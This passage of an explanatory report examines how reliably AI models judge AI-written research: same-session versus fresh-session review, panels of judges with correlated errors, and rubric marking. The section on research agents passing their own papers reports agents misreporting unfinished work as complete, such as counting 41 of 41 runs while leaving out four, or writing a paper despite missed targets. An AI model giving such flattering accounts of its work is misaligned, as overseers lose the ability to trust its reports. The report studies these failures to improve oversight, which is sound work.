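The models also had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui presented three small models' own real mistakes to them in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had corrected none of these mistakes in their original replies, so presenting them as the user's helped a little. The models probably could not have corrected most of the remaining mistakes, whoever appeared to have made them.

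*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate code as more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In a related test on risky code, a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias.

### A fresh session against the same session

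Song compared the two kinds of session directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, but no research papers. Five errors were then planted in each of the 30 artifacts, 150 in total. One error, for example, made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

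Song counted a reported problem as correct only if it matched a planted error, and scored the reviews with F1, the combination of precision and recall used to test PaperCritic:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a paper contains five planted errors and a review reports five problems, two of them planted errors, the review's precision, recall and F1 are all 40%. Adding ten unfounded complaints leaves recall unchanged but lowers precision to 13% and F1 to 20%.

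| Review | What the model sees | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Same session | Full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Second review in same session | Full conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

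The first version of the study, from March 2026, tested only run 1 for significance and reported that the fresh session had come first in all three runs. Song later corrected the ranking, because the fresh session had come first only in run 1. The correction also excluded the third run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have come from the model.

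Excluding the doubtful run, which had a low F1 of 19.4%, changes the main conclusion. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points and not significant (p = 0.26). Including it would make the lead significant (p = 0.043).

The fresh session's lead over a second review in the same session remained significant (p = 0.004), but most of that lead comes from run 1. In the other two runs, the fresh session averaged about 24% and the second same-session review about 23%. Language may also have affected the comparison, because the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, and fresh-session reviews tended to be written in English and same-session reviews in Korean.

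The single same-session review listed more problems per artifact than the fresh-session review (5.6 against 4.5), so it wasn't lenient in that sense. It also found slightly more of the planted errors. The fresh session found more of the critical errors (40% against 32%), but Song did not test that difference for significance.

However, the experiment may understate anchoring. According to Song's run logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation would have contained no reasoning defending them. By contrast, a research agent that has chosen a bad baseline has usually explained why it is a good one.

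### How research agents pass their own papers

In their benchmark of AI-written papers, Lee and colleagues relaunched each agent in the same workspace after it ended its session and had it assess the work there. They repeated this for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if the agent judged its submission complete. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete by the scientists' rubric.

Lee and colleagues then read the working records of 64 randomly chosen submissions, covering all nine agents. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently: it treated a limited check as proof that it met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote the shortfall down or carried on instead of fixing it.

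In one lenient check, Claude Fable 5 counted 41 of 41 runs as completed, leaving out four planned runs. It relied on this count in later reviews and never compared it with the original plan. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target for data efficiency and did worse on all three materials in a transfer test. It wrote the paper anyway, then checked that its experimental records were complete, which is an easier question than whether the method had met its goals.

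These records are strong evidence that agents pass unfinished work, but they don't show that reviewing in the same conversation is the cause, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare these reviews with reviews from a fresh session. The closest comparison comes from GPT-6-Astra, which wrote 15 of the papers and also graded them as a separate judge. As a judge, it found only one of its own papers complete and failed four on integrity, so the same model can be strict about its own work. But the judge also had a demanding rubric, so its strictness may have come from the rubric rather than the separate session.

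### A score supplied in advance

A shared conversation may also contain an earlier verdict. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested a similar situation by giving models a score before they wrote a review. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-10B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B reviewed 98 health-research outputs that specialists had rated from 1 to 4.

When the prompt included the specialists' rating, the models' scores matched it more often in every set-up. For the largest model, matches rose from 63.9% to 84.4%. To test whether the models were copying the rating, Preiss and Yang also supplied each score from 1 to 4 for the same paper. The models' final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same rating would match it in 25% of cases, so the models rarely copied.

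The written reasons changed with the scores. When the supplied rating led Llama-3.1-8B to raise a score that had been too low, it also described more strengths and fewer weaknesses. When the rating led it to lower a score, it usually praised the work's novelty less.

But the models rarely found the specialists' reasons for a low rating. Even when they correctly lowered a score, their reviews covered only about a quarter of the specialists' criticisms, by another model's count, compared with about three quarters of the specialists' positive points when they correctly raised one. A judge that has seen an earlier verdict may therefore repeat it and write a rationale to fit, without having found the faults that justify it.

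Preiss and Yang supplied scores from outside the conversation, and the scores in their main test were correct. A wrong score that the judge itself gave earlier could have a stronger or weaker effect. Current models may also respond differently from Llama and Falcon.

### What a fresh session can remove and what it leaves

Starting a fresh session removes the old reasoning, any earlier verdict and the most obvious sign of who wrote the paper. It doesn't change what the model knows or tends to overlook. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same artifacts, measured how often different reviews found the same errors. Of the errors found by either a fresh-session review or a same-session review, both found 59.9%. Two fresh-session reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so changing the session did not noticeably change which errors the model found. The overlap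 between a fresh-session review by Claude and a review by GPT-5.4 was lower, at 46.1%.

Mistakes in the supplied files also carry over to a new session. If a new session of Claude Fable 5 had received the faulty completion check, it could have accepted the same result of 41 out of 41. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the original plan, the code and the raw logs, but not the agent's own summaries. Leaving out the logs as well would hide facts such as the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reports that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. Starting a new session doesn't provide that feedback by itself.

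Song also tried the method on the draft of *Cross-Context Review*, which Claude had helped to write. One fresh session found 15 errors, including two mismatches between the abstract and the results tables. A later session focused on the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The earlier session had missed all seven. The first published version still included the doubtful run, the false claim about all three runs and figures that Song had wrongly attributed to Tsui. Song found those mistakes only by going back to the session records and the cited papers.

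## Whether adding judges makes the verdict more reliable

A fresh session doesn't change what a model tends to overlook, so many designers add other models as judges. They can combine the judges' outputs by voting or pooling. Voting turns several verdicts into one, by majority or average. Pooling keeps every criticism any judge makes, so that fewer errors go unnoticed.

### Voting on a verdict and pooling criticisms

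The hypothetical text-only judge described earlier flags 60% of the papers with an integrity failure and 10% of the others. The table shows what several such judges achieve together if their errors are independent. Pooling holds a paper back if any judge flags it, while voting does so only if more than half of them flag it.

| Judges | Flawed papers caught by pooling | Sound papers flagged by pooling | Flawed papers caught by majority vote | Sound papers flagged by majority vote |
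|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 65% | 3% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 61% | 73% | 0.1% |

Pooling three judges catches 93.6% of flawed papers, since all three miss one 6.4% of the time (0.4³). It also flags 27.1% of sound papers, since all three pass one 72.9% of the time (0.9³). Each extra judge raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms but improves detection slowly. An editor can choose a rule in between, such as the earlier one of holding back a paper after three flags out of nine.

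A majority vote can discard an error that the best judge found. If three independent judges catch 60%, 40% and 17% of flawed papers, a majority vote catches only 33%, while counting every flaw that at least one judge finds catches 80%. Hamroun's test of four models showed gaps this wide between models.

Pooling judges' criticisms is most useful when someone checks each one, because then a false criticism takes some time to read but doesn't get a paper rejected. However, the pooled list can contain a larger share of false criticisms than any single review. Suppose three judges each make four correct criticisms and one false one, and the only overlap is two correct criticisms that all three make. After merging the duplicates, the list has eight correct criticisms and three false ones, so the false share rises from 20% to 27%.

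### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The formula in the example paper about averaging neural networks applies to judges too. If k judges have errors with variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, their average has an error variance of s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

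m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 papers wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 9 papers. If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors, r, is about 0.38.

Kohli measured r for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of short statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

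9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than about 2.6 judges, however large it is. Five judges already give 1.95. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. The last column gives the panel's estimated accuracy if the same judges had made independent errors.

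| Task | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Weighted vote | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on one task and 2.5 to 6.5 points lower on the other three. This comparison puts the panel at a disadvantage, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. The panel did better than its average member, scoring 72.0% in the main test against an average of 67.5%.

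Weighted voting counts the votes of more accurate judges more heavily, but no weighting can correct a case that every judge gets wrong. It barely helped, even though Kohli used correct answers to set the weights. In the main test, it closed less than 1% of the 22-point gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges. A method that infers each judge's weaknesses from the votes alone closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy in the main test.

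Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different companies. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

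These were short classification tasks, not reviews of research, and the models are now old. Some pairs are also ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most human labelers did not choose. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labelers agreed, and RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest figure.

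*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, they would match 33% of the time.

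A correlation of this size would make the nine-judge panel much less reliable at checking for integrity failures. The table applies Kohli's correlation of 0.391 to both the flawed and the sound papers, using a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial distribution). The last column assumes the failure rate of about 84% that Lee and colleagues found.

| Reviewer | Flawed papers caught | Sound papers flagged | Flawed share of passed papers |
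|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10% | 71% |
| Nine judges, three flags needed, independent errors | 97.5% | 5.3% | 13% |
| Nine judges, three flags needed, r = 0.391 | 78% | 14% | 58% |

The correlated panel is still better than one judge, but most of the papers it passes are flawed. Nobody has measured r for integrity failures in AI-written papers. It could be higher for text-only judges, because they will all miss an invented experiment that leaves no sign in the text.

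### A bias that every judge shares

Averaging scores has another limit, which applies even when the judges vary independently. Suppose each judge's score differs from the right score by a shared bias b, plus its own variation with standard deviation s. If the variations of two judges have correlation r, the expected squared error of the average of k judges is

b² + s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The second term is the variance from the previous formula. The first term doesn't contain k, because averaging scores that are all one point too high gives an average that is one point too high.

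Suppose a weak but polished paper deserves 4 out of 10 and judges give it 5 on average, so b = 1. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column shows the typical error in points, calculated as the square root of the expected squared error.

| Panel | From bias | From variation | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
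| Nine judges, r = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Nine judges, r = 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited judges, r = 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.38 |

Nine correlated judges reduce the typical error from 1.80 to 1.43 points, and adding more could lower it only to 1.38. Even if the judges were uncorrelated, the error could not fall below one point.

Model reviewers do share biases of this kind. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, GPT-5.1 gave 60 ICLR 2026 papers an average of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. Averaging the two models gives 6.7, still 2.4 points above the human score. The AI reviewers' scores also depended on the writing, rising by 0.45 points when a language model rewrote the papers without changing the science. A conference therefore couldn't remove the bias by accepting the highest-ranked papers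 instead of using a fixed score, which would work only if the models inflated every paper equally.

A shared bias may also affect panels with a much simpler job. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to decide whether a review had caught a planted error. A person checked the panel's decisions for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel credited the review with catching the error and the person did not. The models may share a tendency to be lenient, but the person may have been too strict, and five disagreements would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

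### Panels that score research papers

The largest study of panels on research papers, by Mueller, covers 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, then took part in simulations of the later stages, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. The study compares the results with what human reviewers and area chairs recorded at each stage.

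A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But all eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. That range isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 2.18, which counts fully independent judges, because human reviewers also share some errors.

Matching two or three human reviewers would be a good result for a conference that only wants to predict human scores cheaply. It is less reassuring for verification, because the models are judged throughout against recorded human opinion. A model that found an error the human reviewers missed would be marked down for it.

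The eight models' pooled reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. But human reviewers miss most of each other's points too. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only 25.8% of a reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper. The papers and methods differ, but eight models together probably catch more of a human reviewer's points than a second person would.

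According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), after the models on the panel read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An editor who saw the final scores could mistake this agreement for extra evidence, although the models had only influenced one another.

Unanimity was also unreliable at the last stage. When nine models acted as area chairs, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. The conference had made its decisions after reading those same human reviews, so some of this difference was inevitable, and it doesn't show that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

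Mueller tested six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, instructions that discouraged conformity and prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses. None both made the judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares the wording of all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 between AI reviews and 0.467 between the others, where 1 means identical. The difference is small, and reviews of different papers can be similar just because they use stock phrases.

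A smaller test compared reviews of the same paper, using 60 papers, and found a similarity of 0.882 between GPT-5.1's review and Claude's, compared with 0.811 between human reviews. The gap became clearer when the researchers used only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so it doesn't come just from similar summaries. But the measure mixes content with style. For example, GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. The result is good evidence that the models write alike but weaker evidence that they miss the same errors.

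### Panels that list criticisms

Kim and colleagues measured overlap more directly, by comparing individual criticisms. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer said that a figure lacked error bars and another disliked its colours, their criticisms did not match. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with people on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

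The AI reviewers seem to have repeated each other's criticisms about three times as much as the human reviewers did. When the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, about 21% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers and about 3% for two human reviewers. That sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 criticisms compared with 8.8 in the human reviews, and each criticism has more partners that it doesn't match in a longer list. Multiplying the match rates by the list lengths suggests that a typical AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, while a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review.

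Pooling AI reviewers still helped. One reviewer made 26.9% of the criticisms in the human reviews, and three together made 46.3%, compared with the 61% expected if they had covered the criticisms independently. For the human criticisms that experts rated as correct, significant and well supported, coverage rose from 36.3% to 59.2%. These reviewers had tools and often the code for the papers, which were written by people.

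Song compared adding a second model with running the same model again, on the Korean code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews together, and the first Claude review found 56. Part of the gain therefore came from adding a better reviewer rather than from the diversity of models.

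The overlap between the two models also limited the gain. With independent detections, the mixed pair would have found

56 + 64 − (56 × 64)/150 ≈ 96

errors, not 85. The figures come from the first of three runs, in which the pairs did best. Across all runs, pairs that mixed the models found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude-only pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Pooling several models' reviews can catch nearly all the errors planted in research papers. In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors, while the general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together found 91. Adding two commercial review tools raised the total only to 93. One of those tools, Refine.ink, was still the best single addition to GPT-5.5, but it cost $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models. The 91 errors could also be hard to find among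 a very long list of complaints.

Shortening such a list is hard. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) generated a large pool of AI criticisms for ten papers, and the pool covered 78.7% of the concerns human reviewers had raised. A selector with access to the human concerns could have preserved this coverage with 32 criticisms per paper. The selectors tested had no such access and lost about 35 percentage points on a weighted measure of coverage.

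The selector can also undo the diversity of a mixed pool by picking criticisms almost entirely from one model. When an OpenAI Sol model chose among unlabelled criticisms from several models, 319 of the 320 it picked came from Sol. Sol's criticisms may have been the best, but Sol also did the scoring, so the test can't rule out favouritism.

How different the models look also depends on the unit of comparison. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared which paragraphs were flagged by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models, all working within the same review system. Their three-way overlap was 0.316, where 1 means they flagged exactly the same paragraphs. People and the models also flagged largely different paragraphs. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised. Kim and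 colleagues' unit could be an entire section, a figure or a claim, which makes a match easier.

### Different scoring scales at Agents4Science

Very few studies have tested a panel on AI-generated research. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a conference they organised in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as first author. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 also went to a human expert who had not seen the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

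| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models agreed moderately on which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48, but they used the scale very differently. The organisers had used ICLR papers to adjust the prompt so that the models' scores correlated with human ones. Correlation stays the same if a reviewer adds two points to every score, so adjusting the prompt this way would not have corrected Gemini's tendency to give high scores.

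*Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) analysed the published scores and found that the highest and lowest AI scores differed by at least three points on 49% of papers. GPT-5 never gave more than 4. If GPT-5 and Claude both gave a paper a 3, it needed a 6 from Gemini to reach the average of 4.0 required for human review, so Gemini's score often decided whether a human read the paper. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

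Averaging gave Gemini more influence than it should have had, but the other two reviewers still affected the result. The average scores correlated at about 0.90 with Gemini's alone, but even three reviewers with equally spread scores and a pairwise correlation of 0.48 would each correlate at 0.81 with their average. The analysis's conclusion that averaging had in effect left the conference with one reviewer is therefore too strong.

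Gemini's extra influence comes from the spread of its scores, not from how high they are. Suppose a strict judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a generous judge's have one of 1.5. Paper X receives 3 from the strict judge and 4 from the generous one, and paper Y receives 2 and 6. Y has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.5. But the strict judge scores X one point higher, which is two of its standard deviations, while the generous judge scores Y two points higher, which is only 1.3 of its own. If each judge's scores are divided by their standard deviation before averaging, X has the higher average. The organisers could have rescaled the scores this way.

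Weighting the scores by confidence would have changed nothing, because the self-reported confidence was 5 out of 5, the maximum, in all 751 AI reviews in the analysis, even when two models had reached opposite conclusions about the same paper.

### Choosing one judge in advance

In three of Kohli's four tests, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, so developers would do better to use that judge alone if they could identify it beforehand. But a judge's score on one task is a poor guide to whether it will be the best on another. Qwen3-32B was the best judge in Kohli's main test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI, which asks the same kind of question about different sentences. Verga and colleagues also found that the best judge changed between question sets.

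Even accuracy on the same questions can be misleading. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Two other models that had each answered 803 of these questions correctly on their own then read Haiku's answers and either kept or changed them. The first row below is calculated from the other two.

| Reviewer | Correct on its own | Errors it corrected | Correct answers it spoiled | Correct after review |
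|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Haiku 5.5's answers) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 786 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but it also overruled so many correct answers that it made the answers worse overall. A developer comparing only the models' accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either one.

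The alternative is to test candidate judges on the actual task, with verified answers. Bui and Mai developed a way to do this with as few verified answers as possible. Questions on which two judges agree can't change which one is ahead, so only the disagreements need checking. If one judge leads by six correct answers and only five disagreements remain unchecked, checking can stop because the other judge can no longer catch up.

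On the multiple-choice questions, the method used about 223 verified answers on average for each set of candidates. The reviewer it chose was 2.94 percentage points more accurate on new questions than the reviewer with the best individual score. On a second task, checking numerical reports, the method used about 157 verified answers and brought no gain.

Verified answers take far longer to produce for research papers. Kim and colleagues' experts spent 469 hours on 109 assessments of papers, or about 4.3 hours each. At that rate, judging criticisms of 223 papers would take nearly 1,000 hours, even without rerunning experiments. A developer would also have to repeat much of the work after each model update.

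Comparing two judges also doesn't show whether either is accurate. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing an answer on 48 forecasts of electricity demand. The two disagreed on only five forecasts, and checking those five proved that they were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight, and that most of their errors were on forecasts where they agreed.

### When a panel helps

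A panel is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best, because it usually does better than a judge picked at random. It also reduces random variation between runs, although running one good model several times does that too. Adding a judge that makes different mistakes improves detection more than adding more judges of the same kind. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three judges with an error correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, which is more than Kohli's nine models are equivalent to.

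A human and an AI reviewer share fewer criticisms than two AI reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that 5.1% of the pairs of criticisms matched between a human and an AI reviewer, compared with 3% for two humans and 21% for two AI reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore contributes new points, but a second one contributes fewer.

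Adding a judge that has different evidence can also make the verdict more reliable. At Agents4Science, the organisers ran an automated web search for every reference and found at least one problematic reference in about 56% of the papers. Another model reading the same text would have had to check the references from memory. Similarly, adding one judge that can open the code and logs should do more to catch integrity failures than adding several that read only the paper.

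Disagreement within a panel can also show which papers most need human review. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* suggests sending people the papers that the generous model scored at least 5 and the strict one at most 2, about a quarter of the submissions. Nobody has tested whether this would catch more bad papers.

In Kohli's results, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs. The panel was right on 90.9% of those pairs, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If people had decided every pair on which the models disagreed, they would have reviewed 68% of the pairs and seen about 90% of the panel's errors. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so people would have found them only by also checking some of the pairs on which the models agreed.

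## Whether detailed rubrics make the verdict more reliable

A detailed rubric makes the verdict more reliable only if the judge marks the items correctly, the rubric helps it find errors it would otherwise miss, and the items measure whether the research is sound.

### Marking a single item

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested the marking step in isolation. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one rubric item with an AI agent's output. The output is a report by an agent that searches for information in 1,615 cases and the step-by-step record of a coding agent in the other 843. Two groups of people labelled every case separately. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases and then settled the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges.

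| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models mark rubric items about as well as people do, although the comparison may favor the people because their own labels helped set the correct answers. Coding records are harder to mark, probably because they are about seven times as long as the reports and the evidence for one item can be spread over many steps. The logs of an AI research agent look more like these records than like a report.

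These scores apply to well-written items. Peng and colleagues removed items that were a matter of taste, combined several conditions or couldn't be settled from the available evidence. About 6% of the original items were ambiguous or unverifiable. A judge that sees only the text of an AI-written paper can't settle "Did the agent train five networks?", so the 94.7% score doesn't measure how well a judge would answer that question.

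The judges' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement and adding requirements that the rubric item did not contain. In one simplified example, a coding assistant was not supposed to repeat its hidden instructions. It refused to reveal a secret key but quoted one of those instructions as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often made different mistakes on the research reports, with an average overlap of 16.1%. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by about 4%. The errors would then be correlated, but a mixed panel could still correct many of them.

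Having one model mark the same item several times helped less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and the gain on the research reports was small. Marking several items in one call saved money and made little difference on the reports, but on the coding records every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

### How marking errors add up

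A judge that marks single items well can still get the whole paper wrong. Suppose a rubric has 30 items and a judge marks each one correctly 94.7% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it marks all 30 correctly is

0.947³⁰ ≈ 0.20

At the 89.4% accuracy of the best judge on coding records, the probability of making no mistakes on a paper falls to about 3%. This calculation is idealised because balanced accuracy averages two different rates, and because a judge that misreads one passage may get several items wrong together. Such clustered errors would leave more papers with no mistakes.

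How much the mistakes matter depends on how the designer combines the rubric items. For the same judge, the table compares papers that meet all 30 items with papers that fail exactly one.

| Rule for passing a paper | Papers meeting all 30 items that pass | Papers failing one item that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 items marked as met | 20% | 1% |
| At least 27 items marked as met | 93% | 81% |

The strict rule rejects four out of five good papers. The looser rule passes most papers with one failure, whether that is a missing figure label or an invented experiment. A designer can avoid much of this problem by rejecting papers only for failures on a few critical items. With three such items, 85% of good papers pass, but so do about 5% of papers that actually fail one of the three.

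PaperBench, the benchmark for replicating published research, uses a weighted average instead. Its rubrics are trees in which the judge marks the smallest items as pass or fail, and each larger task gets the weighted average of the items below it. The rubrics for its 20 papers contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail items. PaperBench tested its judge against human gradings of replication attempts, and the best version, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. An average works well for measuring how much of a replication an agent has finished, but it is a poor way to verify a paper, because one false result can invalidate the conclusion while barely lowering the score.

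Lee and colleagues used the strict rule, under which a single item can decide the verdict. Their repeated gradings show that consistent marks on individual items don't guarantee a consistent verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same mark all four times on 92.7% of the integrity items, and GPT-6-Astra did so on 87.6%. But Opus 5.5 was less consistent on whether a paper passed the integrity check as a whole, giving a consistent verdict on 69.2% of papers against GPT-6-Astra's 86.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5's marks changed more often on items that decided the outcome, while GPT-6-Astra's changed more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons.

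### Whether longer instructions find more errors

The best evidence on prompt length comes from the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, who gave the same models three different prompts. The shortest is a 27-word request for a referee report. The middle one is a 471-word instruction to check citations, numbers, mathematics and logical consistency, with a brief example of each. The longest, at 5,946 words, also includes detailed guidance on how to check. The longer prompts are instructions rather than scored lists, but comparing the three tests whether telling a judge what to look for helps it find more errors.

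In the table, "Claude Code" refers to Claude Opus 4.7 with tools. The false-positive rate is the share of clearly wrong flags among all the flags a reviewer raised on clean papers.

| Field | Reviewer | Errors found, 27 words | 471 words | 5,946 words | False-positive rate, 27 words | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
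| | GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| | Claude Code | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Machine learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
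| | Claude Code | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

In astrophysics, the longest prompt greatly improved the two weaker models' results but added only 0.8 points for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In machine learning, it improved all three models' results, adding 17.2 points for GPT-5.5.

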